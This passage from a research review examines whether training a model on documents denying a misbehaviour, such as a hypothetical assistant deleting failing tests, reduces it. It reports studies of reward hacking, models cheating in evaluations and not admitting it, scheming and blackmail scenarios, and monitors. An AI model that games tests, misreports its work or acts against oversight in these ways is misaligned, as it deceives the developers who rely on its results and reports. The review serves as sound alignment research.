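Without the monitoring scenario, the two groups started with similar levels of misalignment. Misalignment then rose about four times as much in the models trained on documents. The last row shows that most of this increase depended on learning to hack, since the same model changed much less when it trained on problems it couldn't cheat on.

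The models trained on documents also learned to hack sooner, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny argue that this longer practice at hacking does not explain why these models became more misaligned. Their training method compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones. Once every answer hacks successfully, none is better than the others, so learning almost stops. Misalignment also stayed flat after that point.

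Inoculation prompts prevented misalignment in the same environment. Models told in their training prompts that hacking was acceptable still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that never hacked. The same idea did not prevent misalignment when models had learned it from documents. Inoculation prompts may not work everywhere, because Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from such prompts in their models.

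### Making a link and breaking one

One possible explanation is that documents can't affect what a model learns from later training at all. To test this, Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AIs that reward hack also tend to be consequentialists, judging actions by their outcomes. Teaching the original Llama to hack did not meaningfully change how often it gave consequentialist reasons in moral dilemmas. When Llama was trained on the documents first and then taught to hack, it gave such reasons much more often. Training on the documents alone had no comparable effect.

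This corpus was about a third the size of the one defending reward hacking, so that larger corpus probably did not fail simply because it had too few documents to influence later learning. The earlier *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li and colleagues, also linked unrelated traits. According to Jose and Stastny, its documents connected certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, and training a model to adopt one then made it adopt the other.

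Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, where a model reads thousands of times as much text. This explains why the documents failed to help. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents made matters worse by strengthening the link between hacking and misalignment. An article defending reward hacking has to discuss the fear that it is dangerous, and the model may have learned more from seeing the two mentioned together than from the defense.

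The content of the documents suggests another explanation. In the magazine article, good AI systems find loopholes and report them to their developers instead of silently exploiting them. During reinforcement learning, the models earned their reward by cheating, whether or not they reported it, which was the wrong kind of hacking by the documents' standard. However, when asked, the trained model also approved of the hacked solutions, so it did not apply that distinction consistently.

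The researchers list several limits. They used one model and one training environment, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their 200 million tokens of documents are probably few compared with what a company would use to teach a model its constitution, and documents about the specific hacks might have worked better. Reward hacking may be an unusual subject, because pretraining text discusses it often and ties it closely to misalignment. They don't know which of these features made that link hard to break.

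If their explanation is right, the wording of a denial matters less than what the model already associates with its subject. A model's training data probably includes many accounts of coding assistants that cheat on tests, and "coding assistants never delete failing tests" would have to outweigh them. Because the data includes nothing about Orrin, "Orrin never deletes failing tests" might be easier to learn, unless the model applies what it has learned about coding assistants to Orrin.

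### Two models with the same answers and different choices

Even when documents steer later learning, a questionnaire can fail to show how easily other training overrides their effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers that follow a charter of fair rules, and another described dispatchers that maximize profit. The researchers finetuned each model on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, then tested it on voyages where they led to different choices.

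With only these ambiguous examples, the models mostly followed the motive in their documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher followed the opposite motive. The table gives results for GLM-4.5-Air, an openly available model, after training on 190 million tokens of documents.

| Documents about | Choices that matched the documents, ambiguous examples only | With 2% conflicting examples |
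|---|---|---|
| Following the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximizing profit | 92% | 46% |

When questioned, the two models trained on the charter both described its clauses accurately, and they stated a preference for rules over profit at similar rates. But one followed the charter in 90% of the test cases and the other in 13%. Orrin's company could not tell which model it had from the conversations alone.

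The finetuning data helps explain this result. The 164 examples showed a dispatcher choosing crews, which is what the behavioral test measured, and did not discuss the charter. Finetuning changed the model's crew choices but left what it said in conversation largely unchanged. Similarly, a company that trains Orrin on denials that it deletes tests, and then on a few hundred coding sessions in which tests are deleted, could end up with a model that deletes tests while still saying that it never does.

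Reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' influence. In a version where the model reasoned before choosing, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

Another of their experiments bears on denials because it tested rules that the finetuning examples did not demonstrate. All the examples followed the charter but used only five of its seven clauses. Compared with unrelated documents, documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without demonstrating them. Orrin's denials would also be descriptions without demonstrations, so this experiment gives some reason to expect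 a modest effect.

Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in a simple invented setting, so the exact percentages could easily change. The fall from 90% to 13% is better supported, because the researchers found similar sensitivity to conflicting examples in three models and with different amounts of document training.

### Asking a model about itself

A model can discuss reward hacking and trading charters without referring to itself. The claim about Orrin raises the further question of whether models know anything about their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked the models to predict their own rates. They tested twelve models on nine behavioral evaluations, counting versions with and without reasoning as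 separate models.

Their main measure was the correlation $r$ between predicted and actual rates across situations, where 0 means the predictions did not track behavior and 1 means a perfect linear match. For Orrin, this correlation would measure how well it can predict the kinds of repository in which it deletes the most tests.

| What predicted the model's behavior | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's description of itself, from a summary of the situation | 0.04 |
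| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing its results in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model's prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the same items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

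Models predicted their own behavior more accurately when they saw the test items, but asking a model specifically about itself did not improve accuracy. Its predictions about AI agents in general matched its behavior at least as well as its predictions about itself, and so did other models' predictions about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer from a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. Newer and larger models were not clearly more accurate, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

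The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is too small to show that the general question is better. But on evaluations of harmful behavior, models predicted rates about 0.15 lower for themselves than for a generic agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Orrin might therefore deny bad behavior even before it has read any denials.

Training on a denial could make this worse. Suppose Orrin deletes tests in 20% of repositories when a deadline is close and in 1% otherwise. After the training, it might answer "never" in both cases. Blandfort and Pawar give a constant prediction like this a score of zero, because it doesn't show where the risk is higher.

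They also found that training on self-descriptions can change behavior. They finetuned four models on records of those models' own measured behavior. The models learned to predict the behavior in the records, but the training also changed that behavior, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before the training. If Orrin deleted tests in 10% of repositories and the company trained it on an accurate report of this, the rate might move to 7% or 14%, making the report inaccurate. The improvement in self-prediction also did not transfer broadly to other behaviors.

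For comparison, the company could ask Orrin how often "Orrin", "you" and a rival assistant delete failing tests, both before and after training on the denials. If all three estimates fell equally, Orrin would have learned something about coding assistants in general or about how to answer such questions. If the estimates for "Orrin" and "you" fell more than the estimate for the rival, that would suggest Orrin had connected the denials to itself.

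### From reactions to beliefs

The documents in these experiments describe a belief, and researchers then look for its effects on behavior. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* tests the same link in the opposite direction. In that paper, researchers trained models on examples of how someone with a certain belief reacts and checked whether the models acquired the belief.

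The researchers took six beliefs from a theory behind cognitive behavioral therapy, three negative (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their three positive opposites. For each belief, they trained models on about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. At most 1.2% of these reactions contained words naming the belief. The test presented new situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. It included types of question that the training had not covered, such as why an event happened or what the person would do next.

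All ten models chose the trained belief more often on these types of question, which were not used in training. The rate rose from 17%, which is chance, to between 31% and 41%. Similar wording explained only a small part of the increase, and training on emotionally neutral replies did not reproduce it.

The belief also affected tasks unrelated to the training. Models trained on reactions from someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" more often to factual questions. When the researchers removed that option, these models answered about as many questions correctly as models trained on the opposite belief, so the training had changed how they used their knowledge but not how much they had. On questions that both could answer, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often.

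The most useful result for Orrin's company is about how to present the text. The researchers put the same sentences in four formats and measured, in percentage points, how far the belief spread to types of question the model had not been trained on.

| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
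| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 | 12.8 | 11.9 |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.6 |

The belief spread furthest when the model produced the sentences as its own replies. First-person wording alone does not explain this, since the first-person thought record had less effect than another person's thoughts. Articles about Orrin are closer to the weaker formats, so conversations in which Orrin reacts to a failing test by looking for the fault in the function might work better for the company. But those conversations would demonstrate the good behavior, so they would no longer test a denial.

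The researchers use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses. When they gave the model a different role, the pattern kept between 44% and 88% of its strength. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift in reply scores fell from about 22 points to 6 after they subtracted each reply's score under a neutral opening, and it no longer favored the trained belief in particular. This suggests that the model had mostly come to prefer certain kinds of reply, regardless of the situation. If Orrin had a similar preference, it might answer "I'd never delete a test" to almost any question about its work, including questions about repositories where it had just deleted one.

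## Measuring the behavior itself

A questionnaire would count "I'd never delete a test" as evidence that the denials worked, even if Orrin had just deleted one, so the company also has to check the repository for deleted tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran into the same problem in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to follow a set of rules while hacking into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it analysed sometimes tried to break the rules. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. AISI therefore used a monitor, another language model that reads the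 full record of a model's reasoning and actions and labels each action. AISI compared the monitor's labels with cases people had found by hand, and it treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some cheating.

### A bad test and a good one

A behavioral test needs a situation in which Orrin could delete a failing test and has some reason to. The prompt must not tell Orrin to do it, because the result would then measure capability or obedience. The prompt should also avoid the wording of the training documents, because a phrase such as "deletes failing tests" could trigger behavior learned from the documents that an ordinary request would not. The company also needs a baseline rate from a copy that never saw the denials, and this rate must be high enough for a decrease to be measurable. The score should depend on what Orrin did to the files.

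Suppose the company puts Orrin in a repository with this prompt: "Every test must pass in ten minutes, so remove whatever is in the way. Afterwards, tell us whether you deleted any failing tests." Orrin could reasonably read the first sentence as permission, so a deletion would show little about what it does unasked. The second sentence repeats a phrase from the documents and makes the score depend on what Orrin says it did.

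A better test uses 50 repositories, each with a real bug that makes one test fail. The prompt is an ordinary request, such as "Invoices dated 29 February show the wrong total. Please fix this before tonight's release." It doesn't mention tests, but Orrin can edit the test folder, and the deadline gives it a reason to take shortcuts. When Orrin has finished, a script lists any missing tests and runs the original tests on the new code. If Orrin's version of the test suite passes but the original test still fails, Orrin cheated, whether it deleted the test, skipped it or rewrote it. Every copy of Orrin works on the same repositories with the same prompts.

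Some researchers make scoring even simpler by using tasks that a program can pass only by cheating. OpenAI has a set of coding problems with impossible requirements, such as a running time that no program could achieve. The disadvantage of testing Orrin this way is that deleting an impossible test can be the right thing to do, particularly if Orrin reports it. Deleting a test is harder to justify when the repository has a bug that Orrin can fix.

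The company should also check that its test can detect a known change. Højmark and colleagues checked their measure of reward-seeking this way by training three models, one to favor the user, one the grader and one the developer. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest gap for the party it had been trained to favor. The company could train one copy of Orrin on examples of deleting tests. If results on the 50 repositories didn't differ between that copy and the original, a finding that the denials had no effect would mean very little.

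### When the documents teach the method

Training Orrin on denials that explain how a test could be silenced can raise its rate of cheating without changing its inclination to cheat. Suppose Orrin tries to silence a failing test in 10% of repositories, both before and after training, by editing a settings file. It edits the right line in 30% of these attempts before training and in 90% afterward, because the denials name the line. The share of repositories with a silenced test rises from 3% to 9%.

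One remedy is to teach every group the method, as Hu and colleagues did by showing all their models the flawed grading code in the test-overwriting task. They used a classifier to detect attempts and ran the code to see whether each attempt worked. Counting attempts comes closer to measuring propensity than counting successes, because a model that tries and fails still has a tendency to overwrite the tests.

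Describing a trick in every group's prompt also suggests using it, so the rate may rise in every group and no longer resemble what Orrin does in ordinary work. A short hint also may not make the groups equal. Jose and Stastny described the hacks in every model's prompt, but the models trained on documents still learned to hack sooner. Jose and Stastny attribute this both to factual knowledge of the hacks and to the documents' favorable portrayal of them, but their design can't show how much each contributed. The company could instead give every copy the same plain manual pages during training, so that all have the knowledge and only some have the denials.

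The other remedy is to measure how often each copy succeeds when someone asks for the behavior. In the example, the company would ask Orrin to silence a test and find success rates of 30% and 90%. Dividing the rate at which Orrin silences tests unasked by its success rate on request gives 3/30 before training and 9/90 after, or 10% both times, which correctly shows that the inclination didn't change. This calculation assumes that Orrin is as skillful unasked as it is on request. It also fails if the denials make Orrin refuse requests. A copy that declines 60% of them would look less capable than it is, and the division would overstate its inclination, so the company should count refusals separately from failed attempts.

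Choosing a behavior that every copy can already perform is a simpler way to avoid the problem. Højmark and colleagues measured whether models wrote list comprehensions or ordinary loops, and any current coding model can write both. Simply deleting a test would serve the same purpose for Orrin.

### One model in eleven situations

How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the setting in which researchers test it. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins et al., 2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples. Each workplace gave the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behavior", meaning actions that go against norms or human intentions. A language model judged whether each sample matched a description written for that workplace, such as the assistant suppressing a particular message.

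The researchers also varied 12 features of the situation independently. Six were strategic, meaning they changed what a goal-driven model would gain or risk by misbehaving. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it, and human review of its actions. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to avoid misaligned behavior or to act independently.

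The table shows how often Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 took the unsanctioned action in six of the workplaces.

| Situation | Acted | Samples | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company email assistant, "alert" version | 3,180 | 3,590 | 89% |
| Assistant asked to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips | 1,522 | 2,569 | 59% |
| Security analyst summing up a batch of automated decisions | 783 | 2,608 | 30% |
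| Spam filter that receives a security alert about an AI | 769 | 2,612 | 29% |
| Slack assistant that sees a message recommending its own discontinuation | 133 | 4,207 | 3% |
| Reviewer of test transcripts from copies of itself | 9 | 1,971 | 0.5% |

The email assistant also had two versions in which the model could leak confidential information, and Haiku 4.5 did so once in 2,944 samples. Changing only the opportunity to misbehave within the same office scenario therefore took the rate from 89% to almost zero. Which model misbehaves more can also depend on the test. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku acted far less often than Haiku 4.5 in the alert version (14%) but far more often as a reviewer of transcripts (79%).

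Some of these rates may not reflect propensities. In the chip-purchase scenario, the unsanctioned action is failing to send the email. Järviniemi and colleagues found in transcripts that recent Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, and they consider a benign explanation plausible. In the transcript reviews, the unsanctioned action is recommending a model for release although the transcripts contain reward hacking. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 7,107 of 7,118 samples. The researchers caution that confusion about the task can explain some cases in this workplace. A model that doesn't recognize reward hacking will also approve it without any wish to hide it, so low capability can raise the measured rate. Asking each model directly to find the hacking in the same transcripts would show how much of the rate comes from failing to see it.

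The most influential features were instructions to pursue a goal, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned behavior, and instructions about acting independently. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal shares of the variation. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* puts the effect of goal instructions and goal conflict at roughly a factor of 1.5 each. The denying documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment changed the odds of hacking by a factor of about 1.4 in the opposite direction. The comparison is loose because the models and behaviors differ, but it suggests that a paragraph in the prompt could easily hide the effect of a whole corpus if the company doesn't keep the prompts the same.

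It also suggests comparing copies of Orrin within each situation. Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with a separate starting level for every combination of model and workplace. A version for Orrin would be

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = b_E + d$$

where $p$ is the rate of cheating, $b_E$ is the baseline level in situation $E$, and $d$ is the effect of the denials, which is zero for the untrained copy. Suppose the denials halve the odds everywhere. Starting from the first, second and last rates in the table, cheating would fall from 89% to about 80%, from 59% to 42% and from 0.5% to 0.2%. The drops are 9 points, 17 points and a fraction of a point, although the effect is the same. If the effect itself differs between situations, a single $d$ would average over the difference, so the company should also fit each situation separately.

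### Tuning the test until something happens

The first versions of these workplaces typically produced no unsanctioned behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues had to modify them, in some cases about a dozen times, and deliberately sampled stressful conditions more often, for example by including a goal conflict in 75% of samples. The 89% for Haiku 4.5 therefore doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in real offices. Some of the models, especially recent Claude models, also wrote that they might be in a test.

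Tuning the repository can bias an experiment on denials. Suppose the company tries 20 versions of a repository on the original Orrin, with 40 attempts at each, and the true rate of deletion is 5% in all of them. There is a better than even chance that at least one version will show five or more deletions, a rate of 12.5% or more. Suppose the company picks that version and then tests the copy trained on denials. If the denials have no effect, the expected rate is still 5%, but they will appear to have cut deletions by more than half.

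Järviniemi and colleagues call this problem circular analysis. They reduced it by trying their changes on randomly chosen models and randomly chosen combinations of features, so that no one condition would benefit from luck. Orrin's company could likewise tune the repositories on a random mix of all its copies. It should then discard the tuning results and measure every copy again, including the original.

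### Near the training documents and far from them

Even a well-made test can mislead if it resembles the training documents too closely. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, reports a study that used Tice and colleagues' documents on a larger model, similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI chooses the aligned action. A second trained on the same amount of text in which an AI chooses the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same reasoning post-training, a mixture of example answers and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. This included no safety training, which could have hidden or strengthened the documents' effect.

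The researchers checked that the copies were equally capable on a science test and on programming contest problems. A difference in general ability is therefore unlikely to explain any difference in conduct, although the copies may still have differed in their ability to carry out particular forms of misbehavior.

| Type of test | Relation to the documents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AI scenarios | Some questions had served as the starting point for the documents | Copies ranked in the expected order |
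| Multiple-choice questions based on an AI safety textbook | Slightly further away | Same order, smaller differences |
| Seven chat evaluations | Different material | The two document-trained copies scored similarly on five |
| Agentic tasks, in which the model takes actions | Furthest away | No significant difference on average |

Where the two document-trained copies differed in chat, the one that had read about well-behaved AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, and the one that had read about misbehaving AIs did better on difficult questions about human well-being. Both scored at least as high on the chat evaluations as the copy trained without documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the subject of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved.

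The agentic tasks included the impossible coding problems and scheming evaluations, which test whether a model secretly breaks rules. The copy trained on aligned documents did best at not falsifying logs or colluding with other agents, but worst at verifying long documents. A company that had tested only the multiple-choice questions would have reported that the training worked.

OpenAI concludes that the harmful effect of the misaligned documents tends to disappear with reasoning post-training. On the multiple-choice questions, however, the aligned score of the copy trained on those documents rose and then fell during reinforcement learning. On most chat evaluations, all the copies improved with more reinforcement learning, and this improvement was larger than the effect of the documents.

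OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and each condition had only one training run. OpenAI also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that other kinds of documents might work better, and that the training may have made models more aware of being tested. The documents were stories about AI systems in general, so the study doesn't test how the statement "Orrin never deletes failing tests" would affect Orrin. The results are still a reason for the company training Orrin to include repositories that look nothing like the ones in its articles, and to repeat the test after post-training.

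### How many samples

Rare behavior takes a great many samples to measure. Suppose two groups have true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The number of samples that each group needs is approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so chance alone would produce a "significant" difference in one experiment out of 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The first three rows of the table use rates from Hu and colleagues' experiments.

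| Comparison | Rates | Samples per group |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to overwrite tests, baseline and affirming documents | 0.02% and 0.09% | about 17,600 |
| Attempts to overwrite tests, baseline and denying documents | 0.02% and 0.01% | about 235,000 |
| Hacking on office tasks, baseline and denying documents | 4.7% and 3.5% | about 4,300 |
| Orrin deleting tests, before and after denials | 10% and 6% | about 720 |

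The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. The formula is only approximate for very rare events. In the first row, 17,600 samples would contain about 4 attempts in one group and 16 in the other, and an exact test would need somewhat more samples.

The second row shows why a denial is harder to test than an affirmation when the behavior is already rare. An affirmation can multiply a rate of 0.02% many times over, but a denial can lower it by at most 0.02 percentage points. This is why it helps to find situations where Orrin deletes tests fairly often before it trains on the denials. A count of zero also leaves the true rate uncertain. GPT-5 never took the unsanctioned action in the 793 samples that Järviniemi and colleagues collected from the alert scenario, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

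### Why training runs are the unit

The formula treats every sample as independent, which is true only within a single trained copy. The company can use it to establish that one copy of Orrin deletes fewer tests than another. But the company wants to know whether denials reduce deletion, and the formula can't settle that because a change of seed alone can make copies behave differently.

If rates vary between runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of a group's average rate is

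$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}}$$

with $R$ training runs and $n$ samples from each. Suppose Orrin deletes tests 10% of the time on average, and $\sigma$ is 2 percentage points. With two runs and 1,000 samples from each, the standard error is about 1.6 points. Taking 100,000 samples from each run only reduces it to 1.4, because extra samples don't affect the first term. Six runs with 1,000 samples each bring it down to 0.9.

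Jose and Stastny calculated the error bars in their main chart from evaluation samples pooled across runs, and they point out that this method can understate this variation. They therefore repeated the analysis with one score per run and used a permutation test, which needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

If the documents had no effect, the labels "documents" and "no documents" would be arbitrary, and every way of assigning them to the same runs would be equally likely. The test's p-value is the share of assignments that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. With two runs in each group, there are six ways to choose which two are labeled "documents". Even if those two runs both score lower than the other two, swapping the labels gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/6, or 1/3,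 however many samples the researchers take from each run. The experiment on warned documents about reward hacking had two runs per group, so it could not have passed this test whatever its results.

| Runs in the two groups | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 2 | 6 | 1/3 |
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 1/10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 1/35 (0.029) |
| 4 and 5 | 126 | 1/126 (0.008) |

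The unequal group sizes lower the smallest possible p-value in the last row. Reversing the labels would put five runs in the group of four, so the reversal isn't one of the 126 assignments, and the real assignment can be the most extreme without a tie. When Jose and Stastny left out the monitoring scenario, their p-value doubled from this minimum to 0.016 because one other assignment gave a difference at least as large.

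A t-test can give a smaller p-value with two runs per group, but only by assuming that scores from different runs follow a normal distribution, and four scores are too few to check that. If Orrin's company wants equal groups and a p-value below 5% without this assumption, it has to train at least four copies on the denials and four on the comparison text. Anthropic used four training seeds in its *Model Spec Midtraining* experiments and based the error bars on the four averages. With four copies per group, the 720 samples per group in the earlier example would be only 180 from each copy, and the company would need more if the copies varied much.

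## Controlling for exposure to the topic

Suppose Orrin deletes failing tests in 4% of the company's repositories before training on denials and in 7% afterwards. The same training also exposed Orrin to thousands of mentions of deleted tests, adapted it to machine-written articles, and changed its weights. Any of these could have raised the rate even if the denials themselves lowered it, so the increase doesn't show that the denials backfired.

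### One copy for each possible cause

The company can separate the causes by training more copies of Orrin on corpora that match in size and format but differ in what they say about deleted tests. The rates below are invented.

| Group | Typical sentence | Deletes failing tests |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | | 4% |
| Off-topic documents | "Orrin writes its release notes in the past tense." | 5% |
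| Neutral documents on the topic | "The audit will check whether Orrin deletes failing tests." | 9% |
| Denying documents | "Orrin never deletes failing tests." | 7% |
| Affirming documents | "Orrin often deletes failing tests." | 13% |

The off-topic group shows the effects of the format and the extra training alone, including the loss of capability that Hu and colleagues noticed in their models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) cites other studies in which synthetic document finetuning reduced capability and made models' preferences less coherent. The off-topic documents should still mention Orrin, because otherwise the neutral documents would introduce both the name and the topic. The research note on warned documents about reward hacks included an off-topic group trained on warned documents about Ed Sheeran and the rebranding of X.

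The groups also need equal amounts of training, which is easy to get wrong when the formats differ. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) compared documents that encourage compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs of similar content. The model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for the model trained on pairs. But the documents supplied about 5.12 million relevant tokens and the pairs only 0.19 million, because the researchers trained only on the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh therefore describe their result as a comparison of whole training methods. The documents' advantage also disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated training, so the company should compare its copies again after post-training.

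A sixth copy would train on documents that affirm a rival behavior, such as "Orrin repairs the faulty function", without mentioning deletion. Its proper baseline is the off-topic group, which deleted tests in 5% of repositories, because neither corpus mentions deleting tests. If this copy deleted tests in 3% of repositories, training on the rival behavior would have lowered the rate by 2 percentage points.

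### Two baselines, two conclusions

Subtracting one group's rate from another's gives the effect of each ingredient.

| Ingredient | Subtraction | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Format and extra training | Off-topic minus no documents | 5 − 4 = +1 |
| Exposure to the topic | Neutral minus off-topic | 9 − 5 = +4 |
| Denial | Denying minus neutral | 7 − 9 = −2 |
| Affirmation | Affirming minus neutral | 13 − 9 = +4 |

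The denying group's rate is the sum of its ingredients:

$$4 + 1 + 4 - 2 = 7$$

The denying group deletes tests 3 percentage points more often than the untrained Orrin but 2 points less often than the copy trained on neutral documents. Denial therefore increases test deletion relative to the first baseline and reduces it relative to the second. Both results are true, so two research groups could report opposite effects from the same data by choosing different baselines.

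The right baseline depends on what the company can choose. If nobody else is writing about Orrin and deleted tests, the company is choosing between 7% with the denials and 4% without them, and it should leave the subject alone. If Orrin's training data will contain many articles on the subject anyway, and the company can only influence what they assert, it is choosing between 7% if the articles deny the behavior and 9% if they don't. In this example, the rival documents would give a lower rate than any of these, 3%, because they lower the rate by the same 2 points as the denials without adding the 4 points for exposure.

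The same ambiguity appears in real results. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) finetuned copies of Qwen3-32B on matched documents about why people use AI assistants. In one corpus, most users want to help others, and in another, most want to exploit them. The models then played a trust game. Each started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. When the models had no record of the other player's past behavior, the copy finetuned on documents about exploitative users sent less than the copy finetuned on documents about helpful ones, but both sent more than the original model. The documents about exploitation therefore reduced trust compared with the documents about helpfulness, but increased it compared with no finetuning.

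The researchers repeated the experiment with another model, OLMo. The original OLMo sent a stranger $2.30 on average, compared with $1.10 after training on the documents about exploitation and $3.40 after training on those about helping. In both experiments, the copy trained on documents about helping sent more than the copy trained on documents about exploitation, but the untrained model fell between them only in OLMo.

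### When exposure outweighs the assertion

An experiment with only affirming and denying groups can miss most of what the text does. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, showed this with text in the prompt instead of training text. They asked five openly available models to choose the cheapest product that met a buyer's requirements. One competing product was inferior because it cost more or failed a requirement. The prompt included a review that praised or criticized something irrelevant to the requirements, such as the packaging. The table shows how much each review changed the probability of choosing the inferior product.

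| Product reviewed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The correct product | +0.2 points | +2.4 points |
| The inferior product | +19.2 points | +17.1 points |

Criticizing the inferior product made the models much more likely to choose it. An experimenter who compared only praise and criticism of that product would find a difference of about 2 points and might conclude that reviews hardly matter. The comparison with no review shows that either kind raises the probability of choosing the product by 17 points or more. The review was in the models' context when they chose, so the result doesn't show how strongly exposure during training affects choices.

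*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports that models trained on warnings learned the content they were warned against at rates comparable to models exposed to it directly. Equal rates would mean that the warnings did little or nothing to reduce learning. But this comparison can't show how much the shared content contributed without a third group that never trained on it.

Averaging the affirming and denying groups is not a reliable substitute for a neutral group, because it assumes that affirmation and denial have equally strong effects. In Orrin's case, affirmation is twice as strong as denial. The average of 13% and 7% is 10%, which would put the effect of exposure at 5 points instead of 4 and make affirmation and denial look equally strong, at 3 points each.

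The subtractions that isolate an ingredient also need the most data. By the earlier sample size formula, about 900 attempts per group would usually be enough to tell 4% from 7%. Telling 7% from 9% takes about 2,900, and telling 4% from 5% about 6,700. The company would have to train 20 copies of Orrin, four on each of the five corpora, including the rival one.

### When the effects don't add up

The subtraction assumes that each ingredient changes the rate by a fixed number of points, whatever else is in the corpus. This can't hold near zero, because a denial can't lower the rate by 2 points in repositories where the neutral copy deletes tests only 1.5% of the time. Using odds avoids this problem. In the main example, the denial multiplies the odds of deletion by about 0.76, which would take 1.5% down to about 1.1%.

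Using odds doesn't help if the effect of one part of the training text depends on another. For example, a model might learn from a denial only if the rest of the corpus has taught it what deleting a test involves. The denial would then have little effect in a corpus that covers this poorly and a larger one in a corpus that covers it well, so no single number would describe the effect.

The denying documents could also mention deletion more often than the neutral ones, because they have to name the behavior each time they deny it. In that case, the 2-point reduction would be the net result of a larger reduction from the denial and an increase from the extra exposure. Counting words, as Hu and colleagues did for their two corpora, can reveal such a mismatch. Replacing the key words, as Meinke and Evans did with "male" and "female", can show how much of the effect depends on those words.

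### What a neutral document implies

The neutral corpus is the hardest to write because any description of a behavior implies something about how common it is. "The audit will check whether Orrin deletes failing tests" suggests that someone has a reason to suspect it. A guide to recovering tests that an assistant has deleted implies that assistants delete them. If the neutral documents hint that Orrin deletes tests, the copy trained on them will delete too many. For example, if truly neutral documents would have produced a deletion rate of 7% instead of 9%, exposure would add 2 points instead of 4, and the denial would have no effect.

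The company could report Orrin's measured rate, for instance "Orrin deleted a failing test in 4 of 100 repositories". Because this is accurate, a model that learned it exactly should not change its behavior, but a model could instead learn only that Orrin deletes tests. The company could also mix affirming and denying documents in equal numbers, which matches the vocabulary of both. The model might then learn that Orrin deletes tests about half the time, and the two halves would not cancel out if affirmations affect the model more than denials do.

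Because these methods fail in different ways, the company could train a separate set of copies on the documents from each method. If all the neutral copies fell between 8% and 10%, the choice of method would matter little. The company could also ask each neutral copy how often Orrin deletes failing tests. An estimate well above the untrained Orrin's would suggest that the documents had affirmed the claim.

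Kumar and colleagues included a corpus in which users simply want to complete their tasks. They generated all of their corpora from the same 1,625 situations and gave each one 12,358 training documents, so this corpus closely matches the others. But it takes a position on users' motives. A sample document describes task completion as the predominant goal of AI use, which implies that exploitation is uncommon. In the terms used for Orrin, this is closer to affirming a rival than to a neutral mention.

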